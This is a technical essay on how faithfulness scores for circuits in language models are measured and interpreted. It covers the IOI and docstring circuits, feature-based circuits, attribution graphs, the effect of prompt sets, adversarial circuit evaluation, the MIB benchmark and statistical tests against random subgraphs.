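Another researcher at Redwood Research was less forgiving and called the IOI results mediocre in a comment under *Causal scrubbing*. The same researcher had written a few months after publication that they no longer knew what scores like 20% or 50% meant. They would have been sympathetic to the view that an explanation scoring 95% was basically correct. With a much lower score, they couldn't tell whether the explanation was mostly right with some small factors missing, or so incomplete as to be useless.

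### The docstring circuit

The docstring circuit is a smaller case with the same mismatch between claim and test. Heimersheim and Janiak found it in 2023 and described it in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*. The model has no MLPs, so no one has to decide whether to leave them running.

A docstring is the description that programmers write under the first line of a Python function. It often lists the function's arguments in order, one per line, each after ":param". If the function takes the arguments "load, size, files, last" and the docstring has already covered "load" and "size", the next name should be "files". Heimersheim and Janiak added extra arguments to the prompts so that the model couldn't succeed just by counting lines. The intact model then chose the right name 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

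Keeping eight heads and resampling all the others gave 42% accuracy. Adding one more head raised this to 48%, and another two raised it to 58%. The final circuit of eleven heads does slightly better than the whole model, which gets 56%, so the circuit's explained fraction is 58/56, or 104% (105% after subtracting chance from both). Removing just two heads from the whole model raised its accuracy from 56% to 72%.

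Heimersheim and Janiak traced how the model moves the argument before the missing one from the function's first line, through the comma after that argument, to the position of the missing argument, and they said which head moves it at each step. The 58% figure does not test these steps. They called it a coarse check of the heads involved and listed a test of the connections as future work.

Miller and colleagues ran that more detailed test. The circuit did much worse when they resampled the edges outside it rather than whole heads. The edge-level circuit did much better with mean ablation. Heimersheim and Janiak could therefore have been more confident or less confident depending on which ablation method they used, and they had no strong reason to prefer either.

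Restricting the heads to the stated positions also sharply lowered the scores for both nodes and edges, the opposite of what happened with the IOI circuit. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that the circuit's heads are important at words that the published description leaves out.

The description didn't give every position. *Docstring official*, a page of documentation for the software used in the retest, explains that where a position was missing, the code kept everything from the first docstring argument in the function's first line to the word just before the answer. This choice was generous, so it probably didn't cause the low scores, but the code also relies on one person's reading of the original post.

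None of this means that the circuit contains useless parts. It passed the minimality test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), which checks for parts that a circuit doesn't need, but a circuit can pass that test and still be missing parts.

Miller and colleagues propose that researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges should ablate edges, and that those who specify the words at which its parts matter should test it at those words. I know of no good argument against this rule, although researchers disagree about replacement activations. By this standard, the IOI circuit's 87% and the docstring circuit's 58% are scores for larger circuits than the ones in the diagrams. The only good reason to break the rule is the amount of computation it requires, which is a serious problem for claims about whole paths.

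### Circuits made of features

Heads and neurons often do several unrelated jobs. Some researchers therefore build circuits from features, which they extract with a sparse autoencoder and which are usually easier to interpret. Testing such a circuit involves an extra decision because the autoencoder never reproduces the model's activations exactly. Marks and colleagues write an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as

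$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the part that the features account for and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is the error. In their 2024 experiments on Pythia-70M, the error made up between 1% and 15% of the variance. They treated each error as another node, which a circuit can include or leave out like any feature.

With the errors available, small circuits did well on subject–verb agreement. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. (That evidently depends on the sentences or on how one counts the nodes, since the 86-node circuit they examined most closely scored 21%.)

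But an error node isn't comparable to a neuron, because it is a whole list of numbers and nobody knows what it represents. Marks and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the test without the error nodes. Removing the errors from the attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage, but removing those from the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest score a circuit could reach, however many features it contained.

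Both versions are valid, but they test different claims. The score with errors included measures how well a small set of nodes, some of them unexplained, carries the behaviour. The lower score, without errors, is the relevant one for the claim that interpretable features carry the behaviour.

Marks and colleagues also ablated parts only from layer 2 onward, leaving the first two of the model's six layers intact. They did this because early parts mostly respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained words that hadn't appeared in the sentences used to find the circuit. The reason is sensible, but the score still doesn't cover those two layers.

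The poor results for neurons may not hold for language models in general. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that neurons can also form small circuits.

### Attribution graphs

The AI company Anthropic uses a related method that produces different scores. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate a language model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Replacing the MLPs with this network gives a "replacement model" that researchers can study instead of the original.

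For an 18-layer model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test prompts included only those the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions didn't inflate the figure.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the transcoder's errors on that prompt and freeze the attention patterns (where each head attends) and layer norms at their original values. By construction, the resulting model matches the original's output exactly, so it explains 100% of performance on every prompt under the measure used for other circuits.

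They then draw an attribution graph of how the features, errors and input tokens influence the output on that prompt. Since the output matches anyway, they ask how much of the influence comes from errors. They take the absolute size of each connection and rescale, so that the inputs to every node sum to 1. Write $W_{ts}$ for the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. The total influence of one node on another, along paths of any length, is then an entry in the matrix

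$$B = W + W^2 + W^3 + \cdots$$

The replacement score is the total influence of the input tokens on the output:

$$R = \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{tokens}} B_{\text{output},\,s}$$

Every path traced back from the output ends at either a token or an error, because errors have no inputs. So $R$ is the share of influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node with inputs, it takes the share of the input that doesn't come from errors, and then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence $I_t$ on the output:

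$$K = \frac{\sum_t I_t \left(1 - \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{errors}} W_{ts}\right)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error, and the feature gets half its input from a token and half from another error. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so it is (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/1.8, or 67%. It is higher because it counts partial explanations.

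On one example prompt, a graph from the cross-layer transcoder and one from ordinary transcoders, which imitate each layer separately, had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78), but the cross-layer transcoder's graph had a much higher replacement score (0.61, compared with 0.37).

Path length probably explains most of this. On another prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the layer-by-layer one. If each step avoids errors with a probability equal to the completeness score, then

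$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

which is close to the two replacement scores. The match is partly luck, since the lengths come from a different prompt. But it shows why a small chance of error at each step can leave most of a long explanation untraceable.

Both scores also fall when researchers simplify the graph for human readers, because the nodes they remove count as errors. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The score fell to 0.70 at the default setting, which kept 55 nodes, and to 0.58 with 27 nodes. The diagrams in the paper are often simpler still. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams because they leave out parts that are necessary but boring.

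Neither score involves removing anything from the original model, so neither is an explained fraction in the usual sense. Ameisen and colleagues separately tested whether the original model behaves as the graphs predict by suppressing features in it. The effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence values in the graphs.

The frozen attention patterns are a bigger limitation than one would guess from either number. In one of the paper's examples, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, continues with "Sally". The attribution graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to it, which is the interesting part. An attribution graph for an IOI sentence would have the same gap, because much of the IOI circuit directs the Name Movers' attention to "Mary"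 instead of "John", and a graph with frozen attention doesn't explain how that happens.

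## How the choice of prompts changes the figure

An explained fraction is an average over a set of prompts, which researchers usually generate for the purpose. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) describes how researchers notice something a model can do, build a dataset of prompts that brings it out, and choose a metric. They often repeat the process with a slightly different dataset until they are satisfied with the explanation. In practice, the dataset therefore defines the task, which for the 87% figure is in effect the 15 IOI templates.

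### Two word orders

Each IOI template comes in two word orders, ABBA and BABA, where A is the name the model should output. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is ABBA, because the names appear in the order Mary, John, John and the answer is Mary. Swapping the first two names makes it BABA.

Suppose a circuit explains 60% of performance on ABBA prompts and 110% on BABA prompts, and the intact model has the same average logit difference on both. The overall figure then depends on the mix:

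| ABBA prompts | BABA prompts | Explained fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% |
| 20% | 80% | 100% |

In the last row the circuit looks perfect, although it doesn't match the model on either word order. The figure also changes if the intact model scores differently on the two word orders. With an even mix and intact logit differences of 2 on ABBA and 4 on BABA, the circuit scores 1.2 and 4.4, and the explained fraction is 93%, up from 85% when the intact scores are equal.

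The real IOI circuit has a gap in the same direction. Miller and colleagues found that it recovers systematically more of the logit difference on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts.

A 2026 experiment on GPT-2 small found a large gap of this kind, though for a different circuit. An automatic search over both word orders together produced a circuit that explained 40% of performance on ABBA prompts and 76% on BABA prompts. On the pooled prompts it scored 73%, much closer to the BABA score than to the midpoint. The BABA prompts must have had more weight in the average, either because there were more of them or because the difference between the empty circuit and the intact model was larger on them.

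The gap between the two word orders varies between models. The same kind of search on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave a circuit that scored 109% on ABBA and 93% on BABA, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the two scores were almost equal.

### Circuits tested on other versions of the task

These numbers come from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, first released in May 2026 and since revised), which examines whether a circuit found on one version of a task still works on another.

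They used the three models above and four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the prompt lists objects in boxes and the model has to predict what a particular box contains. They wrote 32 variants in total. Some changed the wording, such as the word order or the position of the queried box. Others made the task harder, for example by adding a third person, or changed its domain by replacing names with labels like "Person X".

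For each variant, they kept the 5% of edges that a gradient-based search ranked highest. They then scored this circuit on held-out prompts from its own variant and from related ones, using the ratio that subtracts the empty-circuit score. On their own variants, all the circuits scored above 30%, with a median of 90%. (The negative IOI scores mentioned earlier came from an older, cruder search method.)

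The scores on other variants were often much lower. In one experiment on entity binding, the prompts listed eight boxes. A circuit found in Qwen using questions about the second box scored 111% on those questions and 33% on questions about the eighth.

When a circuit scores lower on new prompts, some of the drop may come from the new prompts making the task harder to explain. The first version of the paper treated the whole drop as a failure of the circuit. For GPT-2 small, a circuit found on two-person IOI prompts fell from 73% to 42% when the prompts had three people. The model gets only 61% of the three-person prompts right, and a circuit found on those prompts scored only 56% on them. If 56% were the best possible score, the wrong choice of circuit would account for at most 14 of the 31 points lost. But a circuit found on BABA prompts alone scored 68% on the three-person prompts, so the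 wrong choice of circuit could account for more.

The revised version therefore compares two circuits on the same test prompts: the one from another variant and the one found on that variant. A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than the variation that Rai and colleagues would expect from the choice of test prompts, typically about 6 percentage points. They compared 136 pairs of variants:

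- in 43 pairs, both circuits transferred;
- in 86 pairs, only one did;
- in 7 pairs, neither did.

So at least one circuit fell short in 68% of the pairs, but transfer seldom failed in both directions. With the boxes, for example, it failed in only one. The circuit for the eighth box scored 106% on questions about the second box, close to the 111% scored by the second box's own circuit. Rai and colleagues take only the seven two-way failures as evidence that the model may solve the two variants by different mechanisms.

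Three of the seven come from replacing names with labels in IOI, which failed in both directions on every model:

| Model | Test prompts | Circuit found on the same kind | Circuit found on the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | names | 73% | 60% |
| GPT-2 small | labels | 83% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | names | 93% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | labels | 84% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | names | 90% | 79% |
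| Llama-3.1-8B | labels | 92% | 78% |

Some of the other failures are less convincing. One Qwen circuit fell short by 5.9 points, just over the threshold of 5.3, which doesn't account for the somewhat different circuit that a new search on fresh prompts of the same kind would give. Addition showed no such problem. Llama's circuit for "10 + 50 =" scored 93% on sums of that kind and 100% on sums written out as questions.

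Two circuits can also have different edges and still work equally well on each other's prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used a meaningless task in which the model reads random words and, when a sequence repeats, has to copy the word that followed it the first time. It searched for circuits separately on common and rare words, in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits differed, and those for rare words were larger. But edges found on one group of words generally helped on the others too, and the edges that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. The test could have missed a small advantage, of up to 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy depending on the model. Even so, a different list of edges is weak evidence of a different mechanism, and a circuit's failure to work on the other prompts is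 better evidence.

### One circuit for two tasks

A prompt set can also hide two mechanisms behind one good score. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing prompts from different tasks and running the usual search on the mixture. For GPT-2 small they combined IOI with sequence completion:

| Circuit found on | Score on IOI | Score on sequence completion |
|---|---|---|
| IOI only | 63% | 24% |
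| sequence completion only | −47% | 60% |
| half of each | 63% | 63% |

All three circuits contain 5% of the model's edges, yet the mixed circuit does as well on each task as the circuit built for that task alone. About 27% of the mixed circuit's edges are in both single-task circuits, 39% are only in the IOI circuit, and 32% are only in the other. Since the circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit leaves out about a third of the IOI circuit's edges without lowering the IOI score. Those edges presumably contributed little to the IOI score, which left room for edges from the other circuit.

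The same thing happened to some degree in all ten combinations of task and model tested with this search method, and none of their mixed circuits scored below 46% on either task. With the cruder method, two of nine combinations didn't show the effect. In one of those two, the mixed circuit scored 71% on addition but only 8% on entity binding.

Nobody would mix these tasks by accident, but a prompt set for a single task could contain two kinds of prompt that the model handles differently. Researchers who saw a high score on the whole set would have no reason to suspect this.

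Rai and colleagues propose a method that scores every edge separately for each prompt, groups the prompts on which similar edges matter, and then finds one circuit per group. Researchers still write the prompts, but they don't have to assume that all the prompts for what they call one task share a circuit.

The method separated different tasks perfectly. In all seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, it put the two variants into mostly separate groups, and in four of those pairs different circuits clearly covered different variants. On the other pairs, it was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. Within a task, Rai and colleagues also had to tell the method how many groups to make, which someone with a new dataset wouldn't know. For now, the method is more useful for checking a suspicion than for discovering how many mechanisms a model has.

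### When the circuit does better than the model

A new set of prompts can also raise a circuit's score far above 100%. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the original IOI circuit on prompts that repeat both names. Their DoubleIO prompts add "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that Mary and John are each mentioned twice. Their TripleIO prompts add another sentence about Mary.

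The three-step algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed ought to fail here, because removing every repeated name leaves nothing to output. But GPT-2 small still prefers the right name on about 89% of DoubleIO prompts, and the circuit does even better than the model:

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Explained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
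| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit does so well because the test setup includes a hint that the intact model doesn't get. In the intact model, the Duplicate Token heads detect that both names are repeated, and later heads receive both signals. One of the S-Inhibition heads then attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", which weakens the model's preference for "Mary".

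The circuit, however, includes the Duplicate Token heads only at the second "John", because "John" was the only repeated name in the original prompts. The test replaces their output at the second "Mary" with an average, which removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated too. Only "John" is still marked as a duplicate, so the S-Inhibition heads steer the Name Movers away from "John" and the circuit outputs "Mary" with high confidence. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after their label for the second mention of the subject.

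Restoring the ten edges that carry information from the second "Mary" lowered the circuit's logit difference on DoubleIO to 1.62, or 77% of the model's. The circuit now describes the model better, even though it performs the task less well.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, because their new circuits for both kinds of prompt use the same 26 heads as the original. That conclusion is fair for the heads, but the circuit that Wang and colleagues scored also specifies where each head acts, and that specification doesn't carry over to these prompts. Neither does the algorithm, which has no rule for choosing between two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues may have found part of such a rule. The model does better when "Mary" comes first, and one of the Previous Token heads mostly attends to whichever name appears first. They left the rest of the explanation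 to future work.

### Looking for the worst prompts

An average can be high even if the circuit fails completely on a small group of prompts. If the circuit explains nothing on 1% of prompts and 88% on the rest, and the model scores equally well on all of them, the overall figure is still 87%. A random test set of 200 prompts has about a 13% chance of including none of the prompts where the circuit fails ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$).

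uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, went looking for such failures in three published circuits. For each one they took 1,000 task prompts and 1,000 prompts to supply the replacement activations, tried all million combinations, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's.

| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst case |
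|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

In the worst IOI case, Sean gives a basketball to Tiffany. The model's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst cases often involved romantic objects, and suggested that other parts of the model become active in romantic contexts. Kisses and necklaces account for six of the ten worst cases, but the other four involve basketballs. In all ten, judging by the names, a man gives something to a woman, and the replacement activations come from a sentence that names only men. Gender may therefore explain the failures as well as romance does, and ten cases are too few to tell which is right. The object's influence here fits a later finding by Zhang and colleagues that the object affects which name GPT-2 small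 chooses.

In seven of the ten worst docstring cases, the replacement activations came from a single prompt, a function with "file" among its arguments. The circuit often answered "file" even though the word didn't appear in the prompt it was completing. Parts outside the circuit evidently influence the answer strongly.

The greater-than circuit was the most robust. Its worst cases combined a starting year late in the century, such as 1694, which leaves few valid endings, with replacement activations from a year ending in 01, which allows almost any. Even then, the circuit's top answer matched the model's.

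The test was harsher than the original tests of these circuits because the replacement prompts could differ in everything the template allowed, which for IOI included the place and the object as well as the names. The median IOI divergence was 5.12, so the circuit did badly on typical combinations too. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso matched the replacement prompts as in the original datasets, the mean divergence fell to 0.59 for IOI, 1.38 for docstring and 0.08 for greater-than.

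The matched test still had very bad cases. The worst IOI divergence was almost 9, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In these cases, the sentences look ordinary, but the circuit gave high probability to a name from the replacement prompt or to the giver's name. So the harsh replacements explain most of the high average, but not all of the extreme failures.

A search like this can only find failures among the prompts it covers. The IOI dataset had only eight objects, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso think the circuit could do very badly on prompts with other objects.

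### Can a circuit be right only for its own prompts?

One objection to much of this evidence is that researchers didn't claim the circuit would work on other prompts. Nainani and colleagues themselves write that there is no prior expectation for a circuit to generalise, since researchers usually find and test it on one set of prompts. A model may also use different mechanisms for different sentences, in which case a circuit can be right about one kind of sentence and irrelevant to another.

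This reply shows that the 87% is a valid measurement for the original IOI templates, whatever the circuit scores on prompts with three people or "Person X". It also supports comparisons between circuits on the same prompts, and the claim that, under the stated ablation, these heads can carry the information needed for the template sentences.

But if the circuit is only for 15 templates, the more interesting claims are lost. The 87% is then not evidence about how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects in general, and it doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do with a new sentence. The three-step algorithm is harder to limit this way, because "remove any name that occurs twice" isn't specific to any template. Anyone who presents the algorithm as the model's method is therefore making a wrong prediction about DoubleIO prompts.

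The reply also doesn't cover failures inside the original prompt set. Both word orders belong to the IOI task as Wang and colleagues defined it, and the sentences about kisses and basketballs follow the same kind of template. A researcher who claims the circuit only for these prompts still has to explain why it does so much worse on some of them. Publishing separate scores for each template and word order would at least show which ones, and would take almost no extra work because the test already produces a logit difference for every prompt.

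## Whether a high score sets one circuit apart from others

If we treat the whole model as a circuit, it scores 100%, because nothing is left to ablate. The model without a part it never uses also scores 100%. A high score therefore means little until we know the circuit's size and how well other circuits of that size score.

A circuit with a perfect score can still contain most of the model's components. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) introduces the toolkit CircuitKIT and reports an IOI circuit for Llama-3.2-1B that recovers 100% of performance when activations from a corrupted prompt replace everything outside the circuit. That circuit contains 371 of the model's 528 attention heads and MLPs, or 70%.

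Circuits with similar scores can also differ greatly in size. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a program by trial and error to prune the edges of GPT-2 small, and compared it with established search methods. The program never searches all of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. It starts from the 3,000 that a quick estimate ranks highest, which Khadka names as the method's main limitation. The score is 1 minus the circuit's KL divergence from the model, as a fraction of the empty circuit's divergence. On IOI the results were:

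| Search method | Edges kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing edges one at a time | 211 | 0.90 |
| Ranking edges by estimated effect on logit difference | 1,000 | 0.91 |
| Ranking edges by estimated effect on KL divergence | 1,500 | 0.91 |
| Trained pruning program | 1,123 | 0.96 |

The first three scores are almost the same, but the largest of those circuits has seven times as many edges as the smallest.

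Khadka also compared a program that had already been trained on other tasks with one that started from scratch. Both soon reached the target score, because the 3,000 starting edges already score well and "any sufficiently large subgraph clears the target". After 200 rounds of training, the one that started from scratch kept 1.3 to 3.3 times as many edges as the other. Some behaviours may have no small circuit at this level of detail. Khadka left out induction, the continuation of repeated sequences, because a candidate set needed about 16,000 edges, half the model, to contain a faithful circuit.

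One solution is to choose a fixed level of performance and report the circuit's size, as Gao and colleagues do for their weight-sparse models. Another is to measure the score at many circuit sizes.

### Scores at every size

Most automatic search methods rank a model's edges by importance, so they can produce a circuit of any size by keeping more or fewer edges. Plotting the score against circuit size gives a curve that ends at 100%, where the circuit is the whole model. With a good method, the curve reaches high scores while the circuit is still small.

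The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, condenses this curve into two numbers. Write $C_k$ for the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the model's edges, and $f(C_k)$ for its score after subtracting the empty-circuit score. Mueller and colleagues define the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) as

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

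CPR and CMD correspond to the two versions of faithfulness described earlier. CPR is the area under the curve and measures the circuit's performance, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 100% and measures how far the circuit is from the model, so 0 is best.

The two measures can disagree about which method is better. Here are two invented methods, with straight lines between the sizes shown:

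| | Score at 0% of edges | 10% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.925 | 0.075 |
| Method B | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.13 | 0.23 |

Method B scores better on CPR because it leaves out parts that hinder the model, but Method A's circuits behave more like the model, so it scores better on CMD.

The benchmark measures circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. It counts size in edges so that different kinds of circuits can be compared. Including a whole node counts as including all of its outgoing edges, and including a quarter of a node's output dimensions counts as including a quarter of each outgoing edge. Circuits made of whole nodes do badly on this scale because each node adds many edges.

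The table shows some of the results from April 2025. "Attribution" methods use gradients to estimate the effect of every edge, which is much faster than testing each edge. The integrated version averages gradients taken at several points between the original prompt and the counterfactual one. "Information flow" identifies parts whose output resembles the next part's input, without changing any activations.

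| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 small | CMD: IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | CMD: hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Testing every edge | 0.02 | not run | not run | 0.28 |
| Attribution, counterfactual prompts | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Integrated attribution, counterfactual prompts | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Attribution, mean activations | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
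| Information flow | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Mueller and colleagues found that integrated attribution did best overall. Its CMD was between 0.00 and 0.22 across all the tasks and models.

The last column comes from a model they trained to perform IOI with a circuit they had chosen. The column gives the chance that a method ranks an edge of the true circuit above an edge outside it, so higher is better and guessing scores 0.5. Testing every edge gave the best CMD on GPT-2 small but did worse than guessing on the known circuit. Attribution with mean activations did better than either counterfactual version on the known circuit, but its CMD on GPT-2 small was about nine times as high as theirs. The known circuit comes from only one model, but the results show that a method can find circuits with excellent scores and still be poor at finding the right edges.

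Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also favours methods that use counterfactual prompts to find circuits, because the benchmark scores circuits with those prompts.

CMD can also hide the sizes that matter most. Each size counts in proportion to its share of the edges, so circuits with more than 20% of the edges determine 80% of the result. Suppose that a method's circuits recover nothing up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upwards. Its CMD on the benchmark's ten sizes would be about

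$$(0.01 - 0.001) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.02 - 0.01) = 0.014$$

which would appear in the table as 0.01. Researchers usually want circuits with a few percent of the edges or fewer, and a near-perfect CMD is compatible with useless circuits at 1%. The full curve would show the problem.

A random circuit typically recovers almost none of the model's performance, even with half the model's edges. The random rankings had CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75. If recovery is zero at every measured size up to 50% of the edges and then rises in a straight line to 100%, the CMD is 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75. At a CMD of 0.68, a circuit with half the edges would recover only about 18%, if the smaller circuits recovered nothing.

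### Testing a circuit against random subgraphs

Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness score for the IOI circuit but gave no reference point for judging it. In 2024, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposed statistical tests to provide one and applied them to six circuits. Two of these, including the one for X-Proportion, came from models compiled from written programs, so the true circuits were known. The other four were the circuits for induction, docstrings, IOI and the greater-than task.

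Three of the tests are strict and compare the circuit with an ideal. Each starts from a null hypothesis that would be true of a perfect circuit, and the circuit passes if the data don't contradict that hypothesis.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts | both compiled circuits |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the model's scores are statistically unrelated to its normal scores | both compiled circuits, induction |
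| Minimality | Removing any circuit edge has a larger effect than removing an irrelevant edge would have more than 90% of the time | both compiled circuits, induction, docstring |

The minimality test needs irrelevant edges for comparison, but nobody knows which edges of a circuit are irrelevant. It therefore adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges, and records how much the score changes. It repeats this thousands of times to find out how much change to expect from removing an irrelevant edge.

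The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three tests. In the minimality test, about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and 50% of the greater-than circuit's edges could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. So both tasks have smaller circuits that perform about as well as the published ones.

The equivalence test is both too strict and too lenient, because its result depends on how often the circuit outscores the model and not on the size of the difference. A circuit that reaches 99.9% of the model's score on every prompt fails because it always scores lower, while one that doubles the model's score on half the prompts and gets zero on the rest passes. The IOI circuit's failure therefore adds little to what we knew from its 87% average.

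Passing a test is also weaker evidence than failing it, because almost any circuit will pass if the test uses too little data. The paper acknowledges that it did not measure how often its equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure.

A more flexible test, called sufficiency, compares the circuit with random subgraphs. Write $d(C)$ for the average squared gap between a circuit's score and the model's, and $R$ for a random subgraph. The null hypothesis is that the circuit isn't much better than chance:

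$$H_0: \; P\big(d(C) < d(R)\big) < 0.9$$

This time the circuit passes if the data reject the null hypothesis. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with an empty subgraph and choose how many edges it should have.
2. Walk at random through the computational graph from the input to the output, and add the edges along the way. Repeat until the subgraph is large enough.
3. Build 100 such subgraphs and measure how closely each one matches the model.
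4. Count how many of them do worse than the circuit.

At the usual 5% significance level, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 random subgraphs. If it beat random subgraphs only 90% of the time on average, it would reach 96 in about 2.4% of experiments.

All four circuits found in trained models beat random subgraphs much larger than typical circuits. The induction and docstring circuits beat subgraphs with 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits beat subgraphs with 90%.

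Beating a subgraph with 90% of the edges sounds remarkable, but it is less so if a circuit needs all its edges at once. Suppose that a task depends on 100 edges and that a random subgraph keeps each edge with a probability of 0.9. It will contain all 100 with a probability of

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$$

So a large random subgraph nearly always lacks something important. The paper uses this to make the test stricter. If a circuit contains everything that matters, a random subgraph should match it only when it includes the whole circuit. The results roughly fit this pattern, more closely for the induction circuit than for the docstring circuit.

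The last test removes the circuit and compares the damage with the damage from removing an equally large random subgraph. All four circuits passed when the random edges came only from outside the circuit, and all but the docstring circuit passed when the edges could come from anywhere in the model. But for the IOI and greater-than tasks, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating just the circuit when the replacement activations came from a similar prompt with a different answer. This didn't happen when the replacement activations were zeros. The paper concludes that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

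### How hard random subgraphs are to beat

The tests leave little doubt that published circuits are better than chance, but that is a low standard. How low it is depends on how researchers sample the random subgraphs.

Khadka compared circuits for seven tasks with random subgraphs of the same size, and the random ones scored 0.00 on every task. The circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges, at most 4% of the model. Random circuits in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark recover almost nothing even with half the edges, so we should expect them to score zero at 4%, and almost any sensible method would find circuits that beat them.

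Seth and colleagues kept many more parts, so their random subgraphs had a better chance. They found circuits for two tasks in six models and divided each circuit's score by the score of a random subgraph of the same size. In seven of the twelve cases the random subgraph's score was zero or negative, so the ratio had no meaning. The other five were all IOI circuits:

| Model | Circuit's score compared with a random subgraph's |
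|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.2 times |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.4 times |
| Phi-2 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-2 small | 2.1 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.2 times |

All five circuits recovered at least 91% of performance when activations from corrupted prompts replaced the rest of the model's activations, and the Gemma circuit recovered 100%. But the random subgraph for Gemma scored about 83% (1/1.2) as high as the circuit, so the 100% alone doesn't show how much better the circuit is than a random choice of parts.

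A ratio still doesn't show whether the difference could be luck, because random subgraphs vary in how well they score. CircuitKIT can also report how many standard deviations the circuit's score is above the random average, which is more informative and works when the random score is negative.

A harder test compares the circuit with the best alternative that takes little compute to find, instead of a random one. Khadka also did this, ranking edges with integrated attribution and keeping as many of the top ones as the pruning program had kept. The program's circuits were at least as faithful on nine of ten tasks, the exception being subject–verb agreement. This is better evidence that the choice of edges matters, because the competing circuits were already good.

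### Different circuits with the same score

Even when a circuit beats every random subgraph, other circuits can score just as well. Suppose three parts of a model each add 1 to the logit difference, and nothing else affects it. The intact model has a logit difference of 3, and ablating a part removes its contribution. If we measure accuracy, any one part is enough for the model to output the right name, so all seven non-empty combinations score 100%. Three of these circuits contain a single part each and have no parts in common.

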